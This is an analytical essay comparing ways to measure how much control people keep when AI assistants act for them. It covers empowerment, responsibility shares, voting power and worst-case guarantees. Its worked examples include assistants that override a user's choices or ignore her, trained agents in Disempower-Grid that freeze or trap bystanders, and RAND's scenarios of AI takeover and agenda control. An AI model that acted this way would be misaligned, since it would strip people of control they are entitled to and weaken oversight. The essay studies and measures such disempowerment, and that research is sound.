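Capacity assumes a person who might do anything, and computing it means searching over every way of choosing. In a small noisy example, a standard procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does this by starting with equal probabilities and repeatedly shifting weight towards the actions whose results are easiest to tell apart. The search becomes impractical when there are many actions and states. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximisation and measure mutual information under the person's actual behaviour, which they call effective empowerment:

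effective empowerment = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

The current state is sₜ, the person's current action is aₜ, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Effective empowerment can't exceed channel capacity when both cover the same actions and outcomes, because capacity is the maximum over possible behaviours, including the person's real one.

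It can be far lower if the woman has the same settled tastes as before and wants the quartet in the garden 93 per cent of the time. Alone, she then goes to the garden on 96 per cent of evenings.

| Situation | Capacity | Mutual information with settled tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 bit | 0.24 bits |
| Obedient assistant | 3 bits | 0.56 bits |
| Takeover assistant | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Ignoring assistant | 0 bits | 0 bits |

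Entropic choice gave the ignoring assistant its highest score in this situation, a mistake that effective empowerment avoids. But effective empowerment, like capacity, is higher with the takeover assistant than with no assistant. The chain rule splits the change into −0.24 bits for the venue and +0.42 bits for the music. The lost choice of venue looks small because she nearly always chose the same one.

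*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this property to train assistants that help people write code. A programmer typing boilerplate, the routine text that almost every program needs, has little effective empowerment because the next text is easy to predict. The assistant should therefore write the boilerplate and leave the rest to the programmer. During training, a language model estimates the probability of each possible continuation, and the method picks the longest one whose probability is above 2^−η. The designers choose η. If it is 1, the assistant learns to keep writing as long as the whole passage has an estimated probability above one half.

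By the same rule, an assistant that knew the woman's habits would book the garden without asking, and most weeks she would be glad not to be bothered. The rule counts taking over a decision as a small loss when the person rarely departs from habit, even though the one evening in 25 when she wants the café might be the one she cares about most. Capacity has the opposite fault, because it counts losing the choice of venue as a full bit whether she agonises over it or hasn't thought about it for years.

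Effective empowerment changes when only the person's habits change, as in the example of the coin that someone stops tossing. If she settles into a routine, her effective empowerment falls, even though nobody has taken anything from her.

### An assistant trained on effective empowerment

To estimate the quantity, Myers and colleagues trained neural networks to distinguish the state that followed a given moment from states taken from other moments. One network received the person's action as input and another did not. If the action makes the true future much easier to identify, it carries a lot of information about that future. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two networks' scores.

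Both networks also take the assistant's current action as input. This resembles the corrected version of entropic choice, but Myers and colleagues hold only the current action fixed. The assistant's later bookings can still depend on the woman's request, so her influence stays in the score. In their gridworld, the method learned less well without this input, especially with many obstacles.

They tested the method in Overcooked, a video game about cooking in a shared kitchen, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 with the new assistant, 69.3 with one that moved at random and 5.1 with one trained by Du and colleagues' method. In a second kitchen, the pair scored 72.0 with the new assistant and 59.4 with the random one, and in a third, 8.4 and 6.0. In one recorded game, the assistant waited until its partner had put an onion in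 an empty pot and then added one too, although another pot was nearly full. The scores show that the assistant was useful, but because they measure only what the two achieved together, they can't show whether the partner gave up any control.

Myers and colleagues also proved a bound that connects effective empowerment to how well people do by their own standards:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) · J

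J is the person's average reward, e is about 2.72, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some reward, but the guaranteed amount is smaller when β is larger. The proof requires the person to choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. It also requires that every state be reachable in the long run, that the horizon be very long, and that goals be spread evenly over all possible states.

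The last assumption matters most for the woman's evening. J averages over goals drawn at random, so it doesn't describe any particular person, and a gain for people who care about the music can offset a loss for people who care about the venue. In the long-horizon limit the proof considers, where the person starts no longer affects where they end up, and today's action is informative about the distant future only because both reflect the person's goal. Someone heading for the garden walks towards it now and is often there later. The measure then depends on how much behaviour reveals about a goal, which is not the same as how much a single action changes. The bound is a reason to expect that raising effective empowerment often helps people, but it doesn't limit what anyone might lose compared with having no assistant.

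Myers and colleagues themselves also warn that an assistant that maximised a couple's empowerment might work against their having a baby, because a family with a new baby has fewer choices of holiday.

### One person's gain and another's loss

The largest set of experiments on loss of empowerment concerns a different person from the one whom the assistant serves. Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a collection of small simulated worlds that each contain a user, an assistant and a bystander. The assistant tries to help the user, and the researchers measure what happens to the bystander:

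disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

In this formula, J is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. A positive result means the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant than with the reference assistant, which moved at random.

Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. Neither can walk through a box, but the assistant can move boxes into or out of their way. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

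| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the first two rows, the difference between the objectives is not statistically significant. In the last two, it is large on the same layouts, so the loss must depend on the assistant's objective as well as the layout. Greater ability didn't always increase harm. An assistant that maximised empowerment harmed fewer bystanders once it could move any box, perhaps because it then had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

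Freezing holds the bystander still for three time steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant used it so often because the bystander's movements made the user's progress harder to predict. The empowerment-maximising assistant computes its score on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so stopping those movements does less to raise its score. Assistants that couldn't freeze anyone harmed the bystander in other ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes stayed on the bystander's goal. Another arranged the boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In a layout where a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, an assistant that could have moved the box didn't, because letting the bystander out would not have helped the user.

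The percentages count layouts with any loss, so a slight loss counts as much as a severe one. An assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed them would score about 50 per cent, and several of the figures are near or below that. Losses are measured against an assistant that moves at random, which also pushes boxes around and, if it can freeze the bystander, presumably does so occasionally. A trained assistant that never froze the bystander would compare well with it, which might explain some of the fall to 27 per cent, but the 96 per cent is much harder to explain by the choice of reference or the way losses are counted.

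The estimator also departs from the definition. For each possible first action, it simulates three steps in which everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random, and it records only where the person ends up. The trained assistant's policy therefore affects the score only through the situations it leads to. This works well enough for boxes and blocked corridors, but it would fail for the woman's evening. It would replace each of her three assistants with one that makes random bookings, so the obedient assistant would score the same as the one that ignores her.

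Yang and colleagues tried to remedy this by training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 further layouts, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum weighs the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives no basis for deciding whether it should.

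### Testing for both effects in one person

Disempower-Grid scores each person separately, so it can distinguish one person's gain from another's loss. But each score, including the bystander's, is a single total in which that person's own gains and losses offset each other. Yang and colleagues prove that a bystander ends up worse off if the assistant often enough takes actions that reduce the bystander's influence, provided the bystander's gains elsewhere are smaller than these losses. If the gains are larger, the score shows no disempowerment, however much influence the bystander has lost.

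A researcher would have to change the design to look for both effects in the user. The layout generator starts the user next to boxes that trap them, so the user has little influence for an assistant to take away. The user would need to start with more, such as the freedom to walk anywhere on the grid. The assistant would need to be able to give the user influence over the boxes, perhaps by moving them on request, and to take over the user's movement by carrying them about. The user's position would then be the prior domain and the boxes' positions the added one. The researcher would fix both domains in advance and record the positions of the user and boxes at the end of each run. The simulation would have to use the assistant's real policy, and the comparison would have to include a world with no assistant. In each world, the researcher would set the user's moves independently of what the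 assistant does, and report the user's influence over their own position and over the boxes separately.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) supplies part of this. It considers one person who takes advice from an AI system, and its index compares that person with the same person alone:

loss = value attainable alone − expected value with the adviser

The index judges both values by the preferences the person started with, so an adviser can't improve its score by changing what the person wants. Part of the loss covers people who keep their goals but can secure less through their own choices. The index then subtracts a credit for a benevolent adviser. Unless the credit and the loss are reported separately, a person who lost a lot of control to an adviser that served them equally well could score zero, the same as someone the adviser had not affected.

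## Can influence be measured as a share?

The woman planning her evening has 1 bit of influence alone and 2 bits with the takeover assistant. Neither figure measures how much of the evening she does not control. Several researchers have instead measured influence as a share, dividing the part of an outcome that depends on the person by the whole.

### What the automation leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, wanted to know how much a person contributes when an automated system does part of the work. They divide the work into four stages:

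- Information acquisition: the person and the automation each take readings of their surroundings.
- Information analysis: each works out what the readings imply about the situation.
- Action selection: each settles on a preferred action.
- Action implementation: the system carries out an action, Z, which may depend on the person's selection, the automation's, or both.

One party's analysis or selection may also feed into the other's. Douer and Meyer define the person's causal responsibility as

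Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Y₁…Yₘ are the automation's readings, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the final action given all of these values. Douer and Meyer attribute this uncertainty to the person because the model contains no other source of noise.

Suppose an assistant recommends the café and the garden equally often, and the woman follows its advice nine times in ten. Someone who doesn't know the recommendation has 1 bit of uncertainty about the venue. Knowing it reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so the woman's responsibility is 47 per cent. It would be zero if she always followed the advice, and 100 per cent if her choices were unrelated to it.

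Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that detects objects and classifies them as targets or not, but leaves the decision to fire to an operator. In their main example, one object in five is a target. They rate the operator and the classifier by detection sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average readings for targets and for other objects. They assume that the operator sees different evidence from the classifier, knows how good it is, shares its designers' priorities and combines the evidence optimally. The operator's responsibility falls below 20 per cent when the classifier is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. The figures are the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because in the model these designs differ only in whether the operator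 has to act. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human "in the loop" does not ensure that the human contributes much.

But this operator can overrule the classifier every time. The share is low because a sensible operator with poor evidence will usually agree with a good classifier. Like effective empowerment, the formula measures how people behave, not what they could do. Oddly, a person who always does the opposite of what the automation recommends scores zero, because the recommendation still predicts every choice, while someone who ignores it and tosses a coin scores 100 per cent.

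The formula also gives the wrong answer for the obedient assistant. The assistant's bookings are among the automation's variables and determine the whole evening, so the woman's responsibility would be zero even though she chose everything. The corrected version of entropic choice failed in the same way. Douer and Meyer's measure is better suited to automation that advises people than to automation that carries out their instructions.

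Douer and Meyer later compared the model's predictions with what people did in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). In one experiment, sixty students played quality inspectors who accepted or rejected items by judging the length of a rectangle on a screen. A red or green light also indicated whether to accept or reject each item. Each student worked with two versions of the light, one right 87 per cent of the time and the other 69 per cent. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half the students and hard for the other half.

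| Rectangles | Light | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard to tell apart | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy to tell apart | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy to tell apart | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close in two cases and far too low in one. Students with hard rectangles and an accurate light kept a larger share of the decision by relying on their own judgement, but they would have done better to follow the light every time. A designer should therefore not assume that a higher share serves the user.

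*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the approach to past events and computes an average share from repeated observations. According to the paper, the measure does not apply directly while people are still learning or getting tired, because their contribution is changing. The same problem would arise when a user hands a few more decisions to an AI every month, which is when someone would most want to measure the change.

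### What the prompt accounts for

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from the person's side. They ask how much of the information in an AI-assisted text comes from the prompt. For a prompt x and a text y, they define

human contribution = I(x,y) / I(y), where I(x,y) = I(y) − I(y|x)

I(y) is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that a language model would write the text y with no prompt. I(y|x) is the same quantity when the model is given the prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a text contains 200 bits of information without the prompt and 50 bits with it, the prompt accounts for 150 of the 200 bits, and the human contribution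 is 75 per cent.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 items each of news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. They had language models polish the original text or write a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. The measured human contribution fell as the prompt gave less information. Three annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and their majority judgement agreed with the measure in 95.93 per cent of cases. But their instructions defined human contribution as the same ratio of information, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ratio matches what people ordinarily mean by contribution.

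Xie and colleagues also applied the measure to real ChatGPT conversations, using Llama-3 to estimate the probabilities. Requests for editing generally scored higher than requests for help with creative writing. In the two cases they describe in detail, the scores were 92.86 per cent for editing and 16.14 per cent for creative writing.

The measure credits the user with everything in the prompt, whoever wrote it. A user who pastes in a stranger's article and asks the AI to polish it gets a high score, and the experiments used summaries written by GPT-3.5 as the human input. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out creative work such as selecting and arranging the AI's output, so a user who asks for twenty poems and picks one gets no credit for the choice.

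The share also depends on the total. When Xie and colleagues asked for longer articles from the same titles, the human share fell. It also generally fell when they raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. In both tests the user's prompt stayed the same, and the share changed because the model contributed more.

### The share applied to the evening

Xie and colleagues compute their ratio for one text at a time. The corresponding average for the woman's evening is I(A;S)/H(S), her influence divided by the variety of the outcome. The table again assumes that she is equally likely to choose any request open to her. Its last column shows a different ratio, explained below.

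| Situation | Influence | Variety | Share | Influence over the venue, relative to being alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| Obedient assistant | 3 bits | 3 bits | 100% | 100% |
| Takeover assistant | 2 bits | 3 bits | 67% | 0% |
| Ignoring assistant | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0% | 0% |
| Takeover assistant that always books the café | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% | 0% |

The share looks reasonable for the first four rows, where it is high when the woman decides everything that varies and falls when chance decides part of it. But if the takeover assistant stops tossing a coin and always books the café, her share returns to 100 per cent. She still has no say over the venue, but because the venue no longer varies, it no longer counts towards the total. A designer could therefore raise the share by removing variety. If the assistant fixed the music as well, her influence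 and the variety would both be zero, and the share would be undefined.

The share also doesn't measure how much there is to decide. The woman scores 100 per cent both alone, when she can choose between only two jazz evenings, and with the obedient assistant, when she can choose among eight. A person with no assistant whose only choice is which of two identical teaspoons to use would also score 100 per cent. The share can also fall when nobody has lost anything. If the obedient assistant also brought the woman one of eight desserts at random, her share would drop from 100 to 50 per cent, although she would still have 3 bits of influence.

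A share can still be useful alongside other figures. It shows how much chance or someone else's choices dilute the person's influence, and multiplying it by the variety gives that influence in bits. It can't replace a measure of options, because dividing by the total removes the size of the total. It also can't replace the split between the prior domain and the added domain.

One repair, not proposed in the papers above, is to keep the denominator fixed. The last column of the table divides her influence over the venue with each assistant by her influence over it when she is alone. Neither extra kinds of music nor an assistant that always books the café can raise this figure. The music has no corresponding percentage because she has no influence over it when she is alone, so that gain has to stay in bits. With either takeover assistant, she keeps 0 per cent of her influence over the venue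 and gains 2 bits of influence over the music.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) takes a similar approach to conversations with AI systems. It breaks a shared goal into requirements and adds up each speaker's influence on each one. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), the findings suggest that AI may have little influence on a project's overall direction but more on its detailed requirements, including small decisions that users don't always notice. A single share for the whole project would hide this difference.

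### The chance of making the difference

Political scientists have a related measure for voters, called the Penrose–Banzhaf measure of voting power. It is the probability that a person's vote is decisive, or pivotal, when all voting patterns are equally likely. A vote is decisive if changing it alone would change the result. Suppose the woman and two friends choose between the café and the garden by majority vote. Her vote is decisive when her friends disagree, which happens in four of the eight possible voting patterns, so her voting power is 1/2.

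*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power* (2021) explains that the standard version assumes each person is equally likely to vote either way and that votes are uncorrelated. The aim is to describe the power that the voting rule gives people, whatever they want. A more general version weights each voting pattern by its actual probability.

In this example, the measure agrees with Douer and Meyer's formula if the friends' votes take the place of the automation's variables. The friends agree half the time, and their votes then decide the venue, but when they disagree, 1 bit of uncertainty is left for the woman to resolve. The average is 0.5 bits out of 1, or 50 per cent. The share I(A;S)/H(S) is much lower, at about 19 per cent, because someone who knows only her vote can predict the result three times in four.

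Neither formula divides influence into shares that add up to 100 per cent. Under Douer and Meyer's formula, each of the three voters has 50 per cent, for a total of 150 per cent. Under the other, each has 19 per cent, for a total of only 57 per cent, because part of the information about the result lies in the combination of votes. So one can't calculate an assistant's influence by subtracting the person's from 100 per cent.

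The general version's result depends heavily on the probabilities. If both friends ask the same AI system how to vote and always follow its advice, they never disagree, so the woman is never decisive. The standard measure still gives her 1/2 because the voting rule is the same, but the general version gives her zero.

A common objection to pivotality is that it gives no voter credit for a result with more support than it needed. If all three vote for the garden, no single vote is decisive, yet the votes clearly caused the result. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* compares this to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Each played a part in the killing, although the victim would have died even if only one had fired. The paper argues for a measure that gives partial credit in such cases. Douer and Meyer describe another solution, which sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N+1),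 where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly in what others do, that would make the person's action decisive. After a unanimous vote of three, one friend would have to switch, so the woman's responsibility is 1/2. These corrections matter most for assigning credit or blame for a past decision. For judging what a person can still change, it seems reasonable to count only cases where her choice would make a difference.

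### Success, decisiveness and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry separated being decisive from getting what one wants. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Luck is a person's chance of getting the desired result without making any effort, and decisiveness is how much that chance rises if the person does try. Together they make up success. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) gives a version that holds for any voting rule and any set of probabilities:

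P(success) = P(decisive) + P(successful but not decisive)

In the vote among three friends, the woman gets the venue she votes for if at least one friend agrees with her, which happens with probability 3/4. She is decisive with probability 1/2, so the remaining 1/4 is luck. Barry's own wording also allows a different split. If she stayed at home and her friends tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would get her preferred venue half the time. Her luck would be 1/2, and voting would add 1/4. A researcher therefore has to specify what would happen if the person did nothing.

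When all voting patterns are equally likely, success always equals (1 + decisiveness)/2, so many researchers have treated the two as nearly the same thing. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this formula holds for every voting rule only if the patterns are equally likely. If both friends share the woman's tastes and always vote as she does, her success is 1 and her decisiveness is 0, but the formula would give a success of 1/2.

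The same separation works for the evening if we apply it to the venue and the music in turn. Suppose she wants a string quartet in the garden and asks for as much of that as she can. She counts as decisive about the venue or the music if a different request would have changed it.

| Situation | Venue: success = decisiveness + luck | Music: success = decisiveness + luck |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0 = 0 + 0 |
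| Obedient assistant | 1 = 1 + 0 | 1 = 1 + 0 |
| Takeover assistant | 1/2 = 0 + 1/2 | 1 = 1 + 0 |
| Ignoring assistant | 1/2 = 0 + 1/2 | 1/4 = 0 + 1/4 |

With the takeover assistant, she loses all her decisiveness about the venue and becomes decisive about the music. With the ignoring assistant, she has a one-in-four chance of hearing a quartet, which she could never have had alone, but she would hear it only by luck. Barry's distinction between decisiveness and luck therefore matches the one between influence and options quite well. The main difference is that luck, unlike an option, depends on what she wants.

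"Luck" is an odd word for some of these cases. If an assistant has learned her habits and makes bookings without asking her, she is successful but not decisive, so by this definition she is lucky, just as if a coin had landed the right way. *Success versus decisiveness* suggests "irrelevance" as a better name, but her tastes are hardly irrelevant when the assistant follows them.

Lukes and Haglund have a more serious objection to Keith Dowding's development of Barry's idea. Dowding calls some groups "systematically lucky" because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. His examples include capitalists, whose interests elected governments tend to protect. Lukes and Haglund reply that calling this luck overlooks capitalists' power, because politicians depend on how capitalists behave and are therefore constrained by them even when they just carry on with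 business.

A user might have unseen influence of this kind over an assistant. The assistant's developer may have trained it to book the right venue because disappointed customers cancel their subscriptions. Changing the woman's request on one evening would reveal no influence, even though customers' ability to leave affects every booking.

Barry holds that people have more power the more opposition they can overcome, which suggests a further test. Lukes and Haglund illustrate his view with Mexico, whose interests tend to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do. On Barry's account, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful. To apply the test to the assistant, we would look at evenings when it would book something she doesn't want. If she could still get her way, she would have power over the venue as well as luck.

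### Who belongs to the deciding group

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, applies related ideas to decisions that people make together. Its model is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. The model represents a decision process by its decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a choice if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

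When the three friends vote by majority, any two of them form a minimal coalition. If an AI system replaces one friend, there are still three minimal coalitions of two, but only one is entirely human. If the AI system alone decides, it is the only minimal coalition. Moon and Boudreaux's main formal result is that the loss of agency has an end state like this, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The measure also has to include who belongs to that coalition, because the number of coalitions alone does not show who is in control. If the three friends required unanimity to choose any venue, they would also have a single minimal coalition, and all its members would be human.

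Moon and Boudreaux suggest that shifts of power towards AI could become irreversible beyond some point. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons for this. AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated.

The model includes three ways of losing agency: people may drop out of decisions, AI systems may join the deciding groups, or AI systems may control which alternatives people see. Pivotality does not capture the last of these, agenda control. If an assistant narrows fifty venues to a shortlist of two, the three friends lose 48 options, but their influence over the vote is unchanged because each of them is still decisive half the time and every coalition is still human.

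Counting members also doesn't measure how people use their votes. The two friends who always follow the same AI system's advice still count as human members. Boudreaux suggests watching other trends, such as how often people override AI recommendations. But in Douer and Meyer's model, sensible people seldom override a system whose judgement is much better than theirs, so a falling override rate could mean either that the advice has improved or that people have stopped checking it.

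RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. Boudreaux says AI has increased his agency in many ways, because he can now write apps and build simulations. But he worries that he will tend to accept whatever a model gives him, so he writes down his ideas before consulting one. An audit that counted only the human members of decision-making groups would not capture his new abilities or his concern about deferring to the model.

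## What if the new options last only while the assistant cooperates?

With the obedient assistant, the woman planning her evening has 3 bits of channel capacity. Splitting that total by domain shows no loss, because she keeps her 1 bit over the venue and gains 2 bits over the music. But these figures hold only while the assistant keeps obeying. If its developer withdraws it, the music is jazz again and she loses her 2 bits over it. If the venues take bookings only through the assistant and it stops obeying, she loses all 3 bits.

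Three quantities separate these cases:

- Present influence is her channel capacity with the assistant behaving as it does now.
- Unassisted influence is her channel capacity with the assistant absent.
- Guaranteed influence is the lowest channel capacity that any behaviour open to the assistant could leave her with.

The obedient assistant appears twice in the table because the result depends on how bookings work. In one version, she can still phone a venue herself, and the venue honours her booking over the assistant's. In the other, every booking goes through the assistant, as it does with the takeover and ignoring assistants. The middle column assumes the venues would take her calls again if the assistant disappeared.

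| Situation | Present influence | Unassisted influence | Guaranteed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Obedient assistant, she can still phone | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Obedient assistant handles every booking | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Takeover assistant | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Ignoring assistant | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The last three assistants differ only in policy, so any of them could start ignoring her tomorrow. Guaranteed influence therefore describes the arrangement she is in, not how the assistant is treating her. It also shows a loss that the split by domain missed. When she hands all her bookings to an obedient assistant, her guaranteed influence over the venue falls from 1 bit to 0, although she can still get the garden tonight by asking.

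Guaranteed influence can't record her gain, because an assistant that can arrange music can also decline to. None of these assistants raises her guaranteed influence above the 1 bit she has alone, so a designer who maximised only that measure would have no reason to offer her one. She would need both figures to choose between the two obedient assistants, since present influence counts the new music and guaranteed influence shows how exposed she is to the assistant's choices.

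### What a person can secure

A minimum capacity in bits doesn't guarantee that she can get the outcome she wants. Suppose she asks an assistant to book either the café or the garden, and it will either obey her or book the other venue, but she doesn't know which. Her request determines the venue in both cases, so her minimum capacity over the venue is 1 bit. Yet she can't make sure of getting the garden, because she has to ask before she knows how the assistant will respond.

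Adam Oberman of McGill University avoids this problem in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* by measuring value instead of information. His subject is an AI system that can only give advice. For any goal the person might have, the value that the person can secure is

W = max (over the person's policies) of min (over the adviser's messages) of V

V is the total value the person collects by the standard of that goal, with later rounds counting slightly less. W is the value of her best policy if, once she commits to a policy, the adviser sends whatever messages are worst for it. With the contrary assistant, let the garden be worth 1 and the café 0. If she always asks for the garden, or always asks for the café, the worst case is the café. Her best policy is to toss a coin, which gets her the garden half the time whatever the assistant does. W is therefore 1/2, compared with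 1 for a person who could be sure of the garden.

An adviser affects the world only through the person who listens, so the model includes a probability, ε, that the person follows the advice in each round. Otherwise the person acts on a choice made without it. Oberman proves that a higher ε never increases W for any goal, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. He also bounds the loss. If each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, a person can collect at most 10, and following the advice 5 per cent of the time could reduce that total by at most 5. The limit is that high because one bad round can ruin all the later ones.

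Oberman requires a measure of power to reflect a person's ability to change outcomes, not her luck in how good the available outcomes already are. He therefore rejects POWER, the average over random goals. POWER gave the woman 0.50 with the assistant that ignored her, although nothing she did affected her evening. A single W can also be high by luck. If she wants to hear jazz, her W for jazz when she is alone is 1, but only because the venues play nothing else. Her W for folk is 0, which shows that she has no say over the music. So Oberman defines a person's power as the full set of W values, one for each possible goal. However, his index of loss uses only the goal the person started with, so it can count the end of a lucky arrangement as a loss of power.

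Another advantage of comparing W goal by goal is that gains and losses don't cancel. One situation gives a person more power than another only if the person can secure at least as much for every goal. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can. Neither ranks above the other. If we assume the takeover assistant keeps behaving as it does now, neither having it nor having no assistant ranks above the other either. Alone, the woman can be sure of the garden but can't get a quartet, and with the assistant she can be sure of a quartet but not of the garden. Channel capacity, by contrast, ranks having the assistant 1 bit ahead.

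In Oberman's model, people can obey a message or act as if they hadn't read it, but they can't learn from it. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, but the model excludes such responses. Someone who reads advice critically can secure at least as much as W and perhaps more, so the model may overstate what that person has lost.

### Accounting for the loss

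Oberman splits his index of loss, which compares the person who has the adviser with the same person alone, into three parts:

loss = (A₀ − Aₜ) + (Aₜ − Wₜ) − (Bₜ − Wₜ)

A₀ is what the person could have attained alone at the start, and Aₜ is what they could attain alone now. Wₜ is what they can secure now even with the worst advice, and Bₜ is what they can expect given how the adviser really behaves. The index averages over the ways things might have gone. The middle terms cancel, leaving A₀ − Bₜ.

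The first bracket is displacement, the harm that would remain if the adviser were gone. For example, an adviser might have persuaded the woman to let her garden membership lapse, so she could no longer book the garden even by herself. The second bracket is the lost guarantee. The third is a credit for an adviser that treats the person better than the worst it could do.

Oberman's smallest example is a single repeated choice. In each round a person picks a hard task worth 1 or an easy task worth 0, and alone would always pick the hard one. If the adviser always recommends the easy task and the person follows advice 30 per cent of the time, the person secures 0.7 a round. Displacement is zero because nothing carries over between rounds, and the adviser earns no credit because it is already giving the worst advice, so the loss is 0.3.

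If the adviser always recommends the hard task instead, the person gets the full 1 every round. But as Oberman notes, this does not restore the guarantee. It is still 0.7, because the adviser could change its advice and the person would follow it as often as before. The lost guarantee of 0.3 and the credit of 0.3 cancel out.

The same accounting works for the two obedient assistants, even though they make bookings as well as give advice. Suppose the woman wants a quartet in the garden, and the right venue and the right music are worth 0.5 each.

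| Case | Displacement | Lost guarantee | Credit | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommends the easy task | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Adviser recommends the hard task | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Obedient assistant, she can still phone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Obedient assistant handles every booking | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The total is the same for both assistants, and it is negative because she is better off than she was alone. Only the separate terms show that in the last row she has given up something she could count on, and that everything she now gets depends on the assistant's cooperation.

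### Power that nobody uses

Oberman presents his worst-case minimum as a quantitative version of freedom as non-domination, which Pettit named in 1997. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI and uses the standard example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. Pettit considers the slave still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment.

Interference can also occur without domination. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, retells Pettit's example of a man who gives someone the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells them to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. If the keyholder makes him wait, he remains free in Pettit's sense, because the keyholder is following his instructions. The woman could similarly tell her assistant to refuse any booking she tries to make on a work night. She would have no influence over the venue on those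 nights, but she would still control the rule as long as she could lift it with a day's notice.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that unused power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that someone might use it. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) measures overall freedom by listing the sets of actions a person could perform together and discounting each set by the probability that somebody would prevent it. He counts sets because one action can rule out another. A person who can do any one of three things but can't combine them has three sets, and would have seven if they could combine them freely.

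Counting sets also explains what is wrong with having to please the powerful. Moen describes Kramer's example of Barry, a bully who lets Ernest eat an apple only after Ernest grovels. Ernest can eat the apple, but he can't also keep his dignity, so he has fewer combinations of options. An assistant that booked the garden only after the woman sat through advertisements would restrict her in the same way.

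Carter has argued that the two definitions of freedom lead to nearly the same judgements about who is freer than whom. But they give different results for the obedient assistant that handles every booking. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that it will start ignoring her. Translated roughly into bits, Carter and Kramer's view would average her influence over the assistant's possible behaviours, while Pettit's would take the minimum. On average, she has 0.01 bits less influence over the venue than she would alone, and 1.98 bits more over the music. She has 1 bit less over the venue and no more over the music if we take the minimum.

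### Roads and electricity

The woman also needs a road to reach the garden and electricity to light it, and other people could close the road or cut off the power. If we measure guaranteed influence by assuming that everyone else does as much as they can to thwart her, she had none to begin with, so the assistant could not reduce it. Almost everyone depends on strangers in this way, and few people think of it as a loss of control.

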